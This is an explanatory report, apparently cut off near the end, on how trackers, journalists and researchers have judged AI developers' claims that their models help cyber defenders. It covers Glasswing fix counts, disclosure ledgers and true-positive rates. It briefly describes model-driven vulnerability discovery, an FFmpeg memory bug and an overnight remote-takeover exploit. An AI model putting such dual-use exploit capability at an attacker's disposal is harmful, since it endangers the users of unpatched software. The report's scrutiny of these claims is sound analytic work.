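# How outsiders have judged AI developers' claims that their models help defenders

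## What do developers claim about defensive benefits, and what would prove it?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models say that these models help people protect computer systems against attack. They give this as a reason both for releasing a model and for sharing it only with organisations they trust. A defensive-benefit claim is a developer's statement that a model, or a way of giving access to it, makes people or systems safer against attack. Most of these claims concern software security, and most of the public argument about them dates from 2026, when models became able to find serious flaws in widely used programs with little human help.

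### How a model finds a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the mistake. Security teams have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Language models now look for them in a way that is closer to reading code than to fuzzing.

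*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple procedure at Anthropic. Staff put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess and adds debugging code where that helps. It then either reports no bug or writes a bug report with a working demonstration and the steps to reproduce the bug. Many copies run at once on different files. To decide where they start, the model first scores each file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important enough to pursue.

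One of the bugs was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. FFmpeg's decoder for the H.264 format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table holds numbers up to 65,535, and the programmers used 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". This did no harm with real video, which has a handful of slices per frame. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, so that one of them has the same number as the empty marker. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour, writes outside the proper area of memory and crashes. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical, because they thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

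This procedure works whether or not the person who starts it has good intentions, and a bug report with a working demonstration gives an attacker much of what he needs. Capabilities that serve both attack and defence are called dual use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledged that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train its model specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which help the model both patch software and break into it.

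The same work gives an offensive example of uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Running the model costs attackers and defenders little. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

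### The claims as developers first made them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model behind these results, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it would give the model to selected defenders and did not plan to make it generally available. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

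The central claim was that in a few weeks the model had found “thousands” of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software’s developers do not yet know about. The severity ratings came largely from the model. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of its reports by hand and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues projected from that sample to the rest.

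Anthropic argued for restricted access, which means giving a model only to approved organisations or researchers. It expected other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted the people who maintain the most important software to start work before then. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, which also helped attackers when they first arrived but became a standard tool of defence. They expected the same of language models “eventually”, but accepted that attackers might gain more than defenders in the short term if developers released such models carelessly.

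A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's general model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By August it had a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for defenders with the highest level of approval. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% and the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1.5%, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest model in the line on 5 November 2026, and the company said it had trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

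OpenAI calls its argument the "defender's window". Its president, Greg Brockman, set it out in *The Defender's Window* after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He says open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind the best restricted ones. During those months, defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws that attackers cannot yet find so easily. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* adds that defenders can give a model direct access to their own code. That advantage is smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

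Google DeepMind makes a comparable claim for its *Fairwind Program*, which offers governments, healthcare providers and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced models as a “critical head start”. Google announced the programme in September 2026 in a post titled *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

### From a candidate finding to a prevented attack

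Announcements like these typically combine three claims: that the model finds real flaws, that somebody fixes them, and that the world is safer as a result. Anthropic's "thousands" was a claim about finding. OpenAI made a claim about fixing in its April announcement, which said that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to the repair of over 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) had made a smaller claim about fixing the previous October, when it reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. A "head start" is a claim about safety, and no count of findings or fixes establishes it. In *From finding to fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026), two Google engineers and managers of software security, point out that each new discovery adds to the workload of a project's maintainers and improves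 security only when they produce a fix.

A finding has to pass through several steps before it protects anyone, and it can drop out at each of them.

| Step | What would show that it happened |
|---|---|
| Candidate finding | The model’s report, with a demonstration that other people can rerun |
| Triage | Results from independent checkers, with the number of findings they checked and how they picked them |
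| Report | A dated message to the maintainer, and the maintainer’s reply |
| Fix | A change in the code, and a retest in which the demonstration no longer works |
| Installed update | The share of machines in use that run the corrected version |
| Attack prevented | Signs that attackers had the flaw, or would have found it, and that the update stopped them |

A candidate finding is a possible vulnerability that a model has reported and no human has yet checked. In triage, people check whether it is real, new and serious. Developers report the true-positive rate as the share of checked findings that turn out to be real. The number of candidate findings can be a poor guide to how many will pass triage. When OpenAI turned its models on its own systems, it identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running system. Some of the others may have been real, since the company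 at first had trouble telling a false alarm from a broken test environment.

If a finding survives, the finder reports it to the maintainer, the person who receives reports and issues fixes for an open-source project. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately and withholds the details so that users have time to update. The usual limit is 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic’s *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Public evidence therefore trails the claim. On launch day, over 99% of what Mythos Preview had found was still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe very little of it. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it kept secret. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that exact text in April,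 but a match doesn't show whether the flaw was serious.

Many flaws also get a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. In its August announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one of them, the software skipped a safety check when it converted values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the number CVE-2026-15903, which outsiders can look up. OpenAI also mentioned over 400 vulnerabilities in "a popular operating system kernel", but outsiders can't check those yet because OpenAI did not name the kernel while disclosure was under way. The catalogue is also incomplete, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without any public notice.

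A fix protects only the machines it is installed on. In follow-up checks, OpenAI found a gap between the patches engineers had merged into its code and the fixes actually running on its machines. Fixes often take a long time to reach ordinary users. A patch can also help attackers, who may study what changed, work out the flaw and target anyone who has not updated.

The last step is the hardest to document, since nobody can observe an attack that did not take place. Investigators could look for failed attempts to exploit flaws that users had already patched. They could also compare break-ins at organisations that had early access with break-ins at similar ones that did not, or measure how often attackers independently discover the flaws that defenders' models find. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* proposed measuring how many organisations have protection,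 how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the fixes work. Anthropic has offered one direct example of a prevented crime. It reported in May that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account. That case involved no software flaw, and its value as evidence depends on whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the transfer anyway.

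### Baseline and net effect

The bank's existing checks are an example of a baseline, which is what defenders would have achieved without the new model, using existing tools, older models or human experts. Developers do publish comparisons, but the choice of baseline matters a good deal. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same task, turning flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. This is a large gain over one older model, in a skill that attackers want at least as much as defenders do. The comparison doesn't show how many flaws a good human team would have found and fixed with the same money. Google used a different baseline for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model that it gave first to a group of cyber defenders. Pogorelec (2026),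 in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*, reports that Google's Chrome team found it more than ten times better at producing high-quality fixes than a model from another laboratory, which the article does not name.

Whether a model makes the world safer overall depends on its net effect:

**Net effect = harm prevented by defenders’ use − harm added by attackers’ use**

Both terms are differences from the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of hospitals would suffer 100 break-ins next year if everyone kept their present tools. If only defenders had the new model, the number would fall to 70, and if only attackers had it, the number would rise to 120. The net effect is 30 − 20, or 10 break-ins prevented. But if defenders could have reduced the number to 80 with a cheaper existing model, the new one prevents only 10 more. If attackers' use of the new model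 still adds 20, the net effect is −10, or 10 additional break-ins.

The subtraction is a simplification because the two uses interact. A model is less useful to attackers when defenders have already fixed the flaws it would find, which is why developers want defenders to go first. Judging a claim for restricted access therefore also requires comparing a world where a few organisations have the model early with one where everybody gets it at once or nobody does. The length of the head start matters too. If attackers obtain a similar model after four months, the benefit comes mostly from the updates users have installed by then.

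### Who can check what

Four kinds of outsider have tried to judge these claims, and each has access to a different part of the evidence. Vulnerability trackers collect CVE entries and, in some cases, records of flaws that attackers are already using. They can see public fixes well but cannot see findings that are still secret.

Independent evaluators can test a model if the developer gives them access. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so they could assess its capabilities and safeguards. Such tests can measure uplift under controlled conditions, but not whether bug reports reach maintainers or how many machines later install the fixes.

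Security practitioners differ in how much evidence they have. Maintainers know how good the reports they receive are, and engineers at partner companies know what the model found in their own code. Others have only the published totals, as the security writer Bruce Schneier did when he discussed Anthropic's May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He objected that the company would not release the details behind them.

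Journalists depend largely on what these people will tell them. In the week of the launch, Underhill (2026) gathered emailed comments from executives at four security firms for *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*. He noted that the wider security community could not verify the findings, because only selected partners could use the model.

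## How many of the reported flaws have been fixed?

Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by 2 November maintainers of open-source software had released fixes for 629 of the flaws it had told them about. A week later the security company VulnCheck put the number of fixes at 217, a figure also taken from Anthropic's website, and news sites repeated it.

VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities to organisations deciding which to fix first. Its researcher Patrick Garrity has followed Project Glasswing since the week after its launch, and his posts usually end with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products. This commercial interest may explain some of his tone, but his arithmetic is mostly correct. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compared his November numbers with Anthropic's, found the individual figures correct and disputed only his interpretation.

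### The count from April to September

Anthropic had published no list of Glasswing's findings, so Garrity began by working out which ones anybody could look up. He searched every record in the CVE catalogue for the word "anthropic" and read the 75 that came up, according to a VulnCheck post of 15 April. He set 35 aside because they concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as its coding assistant Claude Code, or in software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them. Of these, 28 were for flaws in the Firefox browser, nine for flaws in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, and one each for flaws in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX Plus.

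Only one of the 40 records, for the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, had an explicit link to Glasswing. This is weaker evidence against the launch claim than it may seem, because eight days after the launch nearly everything Mythos Preview had found was still secret and could not have turned up in a search of public records. Garrity himself pointed out that the organisations that issue CVE numbers fill in the credit field in different ways, so the search could have missed some flaws. It could also have counted too many, since 30 of the 40 records were already in the catalogue before Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April. The April count did show that outsiders could check little of the launch claim.

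He then kept a running list and widened his method, which now draws on CVE records, GitHub security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own publications. He also reads advisories by hand to find flaws missing from the records.

On 22 May Anthropic opened its dashboard, which then showed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) shared that figure with a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic also released its disclosure ledger, a public list of the findings it has reported or plans to report. At first, an entry shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainer, the entry also shows a status and severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

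Sources soon gave different counts of fixed flaws. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found 27 fixed entries on 9 June and noted that the ledger had not changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gave 97 fixes for the 1,596 reports. Anthropic's update in May gave 75, because it counted only flaws of high or critical severity, of which it had reported an estimated 530. *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called the numbers hard to make sense of and charted them in a flow diagram, from 23,019 candidate findings to 88 public advisories.

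Garrity also estimated that Anthropic, which had taken roughly 60 days to send 1,596 reports, would need about 2.4 years at that pace to get through all 23,019 candidates. He acknowledged that many of them might be ruled out in triage. The backlog has since grown. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates rose by 14,947 and the number of reports by 3,491, or roughly one report for every four new candidates.

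Anthropic next updated the ledger at the end of the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries against a new total of 26,153 candidates. Of those entries, 202 were fixed, 2,096 were with maintainers who had not yet fixed them, and 191 had not yet been reported by Anthropic. The rest were withdrawals and two duplicates. He correctly calculated that the 202 fixes were 0.8% of the 26,153 candidates, and other writers repeated the figure.

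In September he also noticed a discrepancy that attracted less attention. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as "patched upstream", meaning that the project itself had released a fix, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. He could not reconcile the two numbers and wondered whether Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too lightly.

### What the November figures count

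By 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. That total includes every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that a Claude model produced, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports of candidate flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of them and released fixes for 629. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, which had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. It had sent 1,862 of the reports after this review and the other 3,225 without it, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every candidate.

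The ledger had 7,349 entries on the same date. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) subtracted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, which left 5,276. (Elsewhere the post gives 1,670 duplicates.) Of the 5,276, 217 were fixed, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but had no fix on record, and 193 had yet to be reported by Anthropic.

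The ledger lists 5,083 flaws that Anthropic has reported (217 fixed and 4,866 unfixed), four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087. The two sources differ much more on how many of those flaws have a fix. If the dashboard is right, about 412 flaws have a released fix but are not yet marked "fixed" in the ledger.

Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after Anthropic sent its report, but it does not define "fixed". Delay is the most likely explanation for the gap between the ledger's 217 fixed entries and the dashboard's 629 patched flaws. In September Garrity could tell that the 202 entries then marked fixed belonged to 113 projects, so Anthropic had apparently already revealed their details. If an entry becomes "fixed" only when its details become public, which normally happens about 45 days after a patch, the ledger will always lag behind the dashboard. KIberblick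 likewise treats the 217 as a subset of the 629. Outsiders cannot confirm the other 412 one by one, though, and have to take Anthropic's word for them.

VulnCheck's November post reported that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of fixes rose by just 15. That is true of the ledger, but on the dashboard fixes rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. That increase of 208 is still far smaller than the number of new findings, but it indicates that fixing had not stopped. VulnCheck's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic also kept growing, from 300 in late September to 442 by 9 November.

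The fix rate depends just as much on the denominator:

| Divided by | Ledger: 217 fixed | Dashboard: 629 patched |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| All 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| The 5,276 entries left after duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| The 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The highest rate in the table is more than twenty times the lowest, and every figure comes from Anthropic's pages on a single day. The 12.4% rate is the best measure of how maintainers have handled the reports they received, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard of. The 1.7% rate measures how much of the model's output has led to a repair so far. It counts every unchecked candidate as a flaw awaiting a fix, so it probably understates the fix rate among real flaws. It would be wrong to divide the 629 fixes by the 3,635 reports that maintainers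 acknowledged, which gives 17.3%, because some of the fixes came from maintainers who never replied.

None of these rates accounts for how long ago a flaw was reported. A flaw that Anthropic reported in October counts the same as one it reported in April, so a sudden batch of new reports lowers the rate even if maintainers work as fast as before. The share of one month's reported flaws that were fixed within 90 days would be more informative. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched bugs, and the rest might take far longer.

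The share of reported flaws that had been fixed rose from 6.1% in May (97 fixes for 1,596 reports) to 12.4% in November. Part of the rise comes from a change in counting. In November, Anthropic stopped including reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn. If all the ledger's duplicates and withdrawals were added back to the total, the November share would be 8.8%, still above May's.

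KIberblick reports a higher fix rate for its own small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects. It checks every finding and sends it with reproducible evidence. It says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects and that 80% of the findings now have a fix. KIberblick is something of a competitor and is describing its own results, and 15 projects may be easier to serve than 680. Still, its results suggest that maintainers can fix most of what they receive when the reports are few and well prepared.

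### Percentages that went wrong in the press

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that "almost 13%" of the 5,276 remaining ledger entries, or 4,866, had reached maintainers. But 4,866 is 92% of 5,276. The 13% comes from dividing 4,866 by all 37,966 candidates. Adding the 217 fixed entries, which maintainers had also received, raises the share to 96%. The error makes it look as though Anthropic had yet to report most of its ledger to maintainers, when only 193 entries were waiting. The real backlog consists of candidates that have never entered the ledger.

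The same article put the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of everything Glasswing had found, but the correct figure is 0.57%. It also described the 5,276 as validated, unique vulnerabilities. Not all of them had been validated, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns on the dashboard that these may contain false positives.

Some of VulnCheck's wording could mislead readers. It described the 7,349 ledger entries as findings "made public", although an entry doesn't name the software while its disclosure period is still running. It also said that its list of 442 CVEs was more than twice as long as Anthropic's list of 217 fixes, which compares catalogue entries with repairs. The dashboard's own count of CVE records was 230, and Garrity's list also includes work outside the ledger. His other percentage, 0.5%, is correctly rounded from 0.47%,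 which is 442 as a share of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to that date.

DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) was more careful with the numbers. It gave the figure of 217 fixes but also reported that Anthropic's dashboard showed 629, out of 5,087 reports. The headline still suggested that Glasswing was not so good at fixes.

### Fixes that the counts leave out

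The ledger and the dashboard cover only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Glasswing's partners also use the model on their own products, and if Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw it found this way, the fix may not appear in Anthropic's ledger or Garrity's list. This could be the largest omission. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than all the fixed entries in the November ledger. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, but Anthropic did not say how many of them Cloudflare had fixed.

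One way around the problem is to count all the flaws that large vendors publish, whoever found them. Garrity tried this in May, when VulnCheck examined the 20 organisations that issue the most CVEs. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly counts CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla. A jump in those numbers would fit the claim that partners are finding and fixing more flaws, but it would not show whether a model was responsible, or which one. Epoch AI also notes that its figures omit flaws not yet disclosed.

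A CVE count also misses fixes that maintainers release without public notice. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to give notice and then has to look for unannounced fixes itself, using Claude, which is one reason it thinks its own figures are too low. By November, maintainers and others had issued 733 identifiers for findings in the ledger: 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. These don't amount to 733 fixes, because some of the flaws have no patch and others have more than one identifier. A finding can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, or two CVEs, as happened with a memory error in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, and with a FreeBSD flaw that lets an ordinary user gain more control of the machine.

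The fix counts may also be too generous. They don't measure how many machines have installed a fix, and they may include flaws that maintainers fixed without Anthropic's help. In September Garrity found 18 entries in the ledger where the patch was older than Anthropic's report. An OpenSSL flaw on his April list is credited to researchers at another company, AISLE, and to one at Anthropic, but he says AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched upstream only if the patch came after its report, so the 18 should not be among the 629. But a later patch may still have been a response to somebody else's report. This becomes more likely the longer a finding waits in the queue, which makes the eventual fix weaker evidence of what the model added to the baseline.

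### Who verified the 129,000 flaws?

Anthropic published a much larger number on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing into a wider programme for security professionals. It said Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) gave the total as more than 100,000 and credited it to Glasswing.

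The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, so the organisations that found the flaws seem to have verified them too. Neither The Hacker News nor Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, mentions an outside body that checked the answers or a common standard for calling a flaw verified. One partner may have counted a flaw as verified after an engineer reproduced it, and another after somebody read the report and agreed with it.

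The 5,500 from open-source scanning has better support. It is close to the 6,009 findings that the six outside firms had confirmed by November, and those firms reproduce each flaw before they accept it. Anthropic hired them, so they are not fully independent, but they did not write the software or run the model. The 5,500 makes up about 4% of the combined total, and outsiders cannot examine the rest.

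Between January and early November 2026, 93,450 CVEs were published worldwide. A subset of Anthropic's partners reported more flaws than that in four months. The survey could still be right, because companies rarely request a CVE for a bug in an internal system that no customer installs, and many of the flaws may have been minor or still awaiting disclosure. But the CVE count and the survey's count measure very different things. Todd makes the same point about the ledger, whose fix rate cannot be applied to the survey.

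Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered. That would follow if the partners that didn't answer had found flaws at a similar rate. But partners with impressive results may have been more likely to reply, and those that had barely used the model would have had little to report.

The survey has even less data on fixes, because fewer than half of the participating partners said how many of their flaws they had patched. This gap matters because partners repairing their own code may account for most of Glasswing's benefit. Fixing just 1% of the 129,000 would mean 1,290 repairs, about twice the number on the open-source dashboard. Without the missing answers, nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can say even roughly what share has been fixed.

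### Why so few fixes?

Schneier had complained about the lack of fixes as early as 8 June. He wrote that Glasswing was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but that almost none had a patch, and that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand". The figures available to him showed that maintainers had fixed 6% of all the flaws Anthropic had reported and 14% of the serious ones. "Almost none" was fair if he meant the 23,019 candidates, of which 0.4% had a fix, but it was harsh on the maintainers who had received reports of serious flaws only weeks before.

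Anthropic had offered an explanation in the update that Schneier was criticising. It said that most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period, that it was probably missing some silent fixes, and that its findings were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches.

The argument about the 90-day period was reasonable in May but is much weaker now. By late August, all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were more than 90 days old. The dashboard listed 421 fixes in early September. Even if all of them were for those early reports, only about a quarter of the flaws had been fixed. On the same generous assumption, the 629 fixes listed in November would cover 39%. The real share could be higher if many of the early reports later proved to be duplicates, but many flaws have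 evidently remained unfixed past the normal deadline.

We don't know how many silent fixes Anthropic has missed, so we can't weigh this part of its defence. There is better evidence that overloaded maintainers are a cause. Anthropic also sells companies a tool, Claude Security, for scanning their own code. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference in speed largely to these companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. The figure is Anthropic's own and isn't broken down by severity. Still, it suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who has to do it, and with what resources, than on how good the model is at finding flaws.

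Anthropic also says that disclosure lags discovery because people have to check the findings first. On the dashboard, it calls human triage "the rate limiting step". In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company said that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". This accounts well for the gap between 37,966 candidates and 5,087 reports, but it cannot explain why only 629 flaws have been fixed, since maintainers had already received those 5,087 reports.

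Reports are also held up after triage. Of the 6,009 findings that the outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates, had already been reported by others, or were unlikely to be fixed. But Anthropic also says that it has not reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to do so. An attacker with a similar model could find those bugs while maintainers are still unaware of them.

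Anthropic has tried to speed things up with a service called OSS Scanner, which sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them. This shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving the checking to maintainers, so it is unlikely to raise the fix rate unless they have time to spare. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

These explanations are Anthropic's general account of its programme. The company had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's November analysis when his article appeared. On its dashboard, Anthropic agrees with its critics that the number of patches is a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed findings, though it describes patches as a slow sign.

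### What a tracker could count at OpenAI and Google

In June, Garrity called Anthropic "just the first organization doing it publicly enough to examine". He could criticize its ledger because the ledger is public. It has a dated entry for each finding that Anthropic cannot quietly delete, and anyone can compare one update with the next.

The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to check than Anthropic's because they are totals. OpenAI said in April that Codex Security had contributed to over 3,000 repairs, and Google DeepMind has announced 72 fixes from CodeMender. To test these figures as Garrity tested Anthropic's, an outsider would need a list of every flaw with the dates it was reported and fixed. Outsiders can check single cases, such as the Chrome flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found or CodeMender's fixes in open-source code, but confirming one gives little evidence about the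 rest.

The totals also measure different kinds of work, so ranking the companies by them would be meaningless. CodeMender's 72 are patches that the system contributed to projects, so a fix was available from the start. Anthropic's 629 are flaws for which a maintainer released a fix after receiving a report. OpenAI counts repairs to which its tool contributed, and that contribution could be anything from finding the flaw to writing the patch.

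Garrity's original method, a search of the credit fields in the CVE catalogue, would work for any developer whose name appears there. VulnCheck has already counted flaws found by others besides Anthropic. Its report on the first half of 2026, cited by Todd, covered 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI. VulnCheck's list for Anthropic had reached only 300 by late September, so other finders must account for most of the 1,061. The search would have the same blind spots as before, and they would be a particular problem for Google. When Google's own engineers use its model to find and repair a flaw in Chrome, the public record may not distinguish that from the Chrome team's ordinary work.

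## How accurate are the findings that maintainers receive?

Every report takes up a maintainer's time, even if it is wrong, and published estimates of how many reports are right vary widely. By November, the outside firms that Anthropic pays had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. In the same month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, accepted only 11% of the 45 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to him (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Both figures are correct, and they differ mainly because Stenberg and the firms checked different findings and used different standards for what counts as right.

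### What a true-positive rate leaves out

A true-positive rate covers only the findings that somebody has checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 candidate findings and rates 200 of them as serious. Checkers review those 200 and confirm 180, a true-positive rate of 90%. If 720 of the other 800 are real too, the model's raw output is also 90% accurate. But if only 160 of them are real, the raw output contains 340 real flaws and 660 false alarms. The checkers would report 90% in both cases. (Statisticians would call this figure precision. They use "true-positive rate" for the share of all real flaws that a test detects, which nobody can work out here because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.)

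Anthropic's checking is selective in this way. After the model's own filtering, only the most severe bugs went to professional triagers, as Carlini and colleagues explained in April. Figures from May show how lopsided the sample was. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Anthropic separately gave results for 1,752 checked candidates that Claude had rated high or critical. Candidates with those ratings therefore made up about 92% of the checked findings, but only 27% of all candidates. (The 92% is approximate, because Anthropic had checked a few of the 1,752 itself.)

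Subtracting one set of figures from the other leaves about 150 checked findings with lower ratings, and the firms confirmed roughly 94% of those. So there is no sign that Claude's lower-rated findings are less likely to be real. But 150 findings are a small sample for judging the other 16,000 or more, especially if Anthropic did not pick the sample at random.

In April, Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on the blog Schneier on Security. They wrote that other researchers had tested similar models and found that a model which catches nearly every real bug may also report plausible flaws in code that is correct and already patched. Skilled people are still needed to sort such a model's output. Schneier and Lie concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were typical without knowing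 the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. They did not have, or claim to have, evidence that Mythos Preview itself behaved this way.

Anthropic has a good reply to doubts about accuracy for memory errors, which made up most of the bugs it described in April. A tool called AddressSanitizer can detect these errors by watching a program as it runs and reporting any access to memory that the program should not touch. If the model's demonstration sets off the tool, the error is real. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg, and when Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the older Claude Opus 4.6, all of them proved real. But AddressSanitizer can't detect a gap in a login check, and by November the public entries in the ledger included several flaws of that sort. Even for memory errors, a crash proves that a bug exists but not that an attacker could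 use it.

A random sample of a few hundred candidates, checked by people who did not know how Claude had rated them, would largely answer Schneier and Lie. None of Anthropic's published rates comes from such a sample.

### From 198 reports to 94.2%

The 89% agreement between contractors and Claude that Anthropic announced at the launch was about the severity of flaws. It does not measure how often Claude reported a flaw that did not exist. Even Schneier and Lie described the figure loosely, writing that the contractors had agreed with the model 198 times, when they had agreed exactly on about 176 of the 198 reports.

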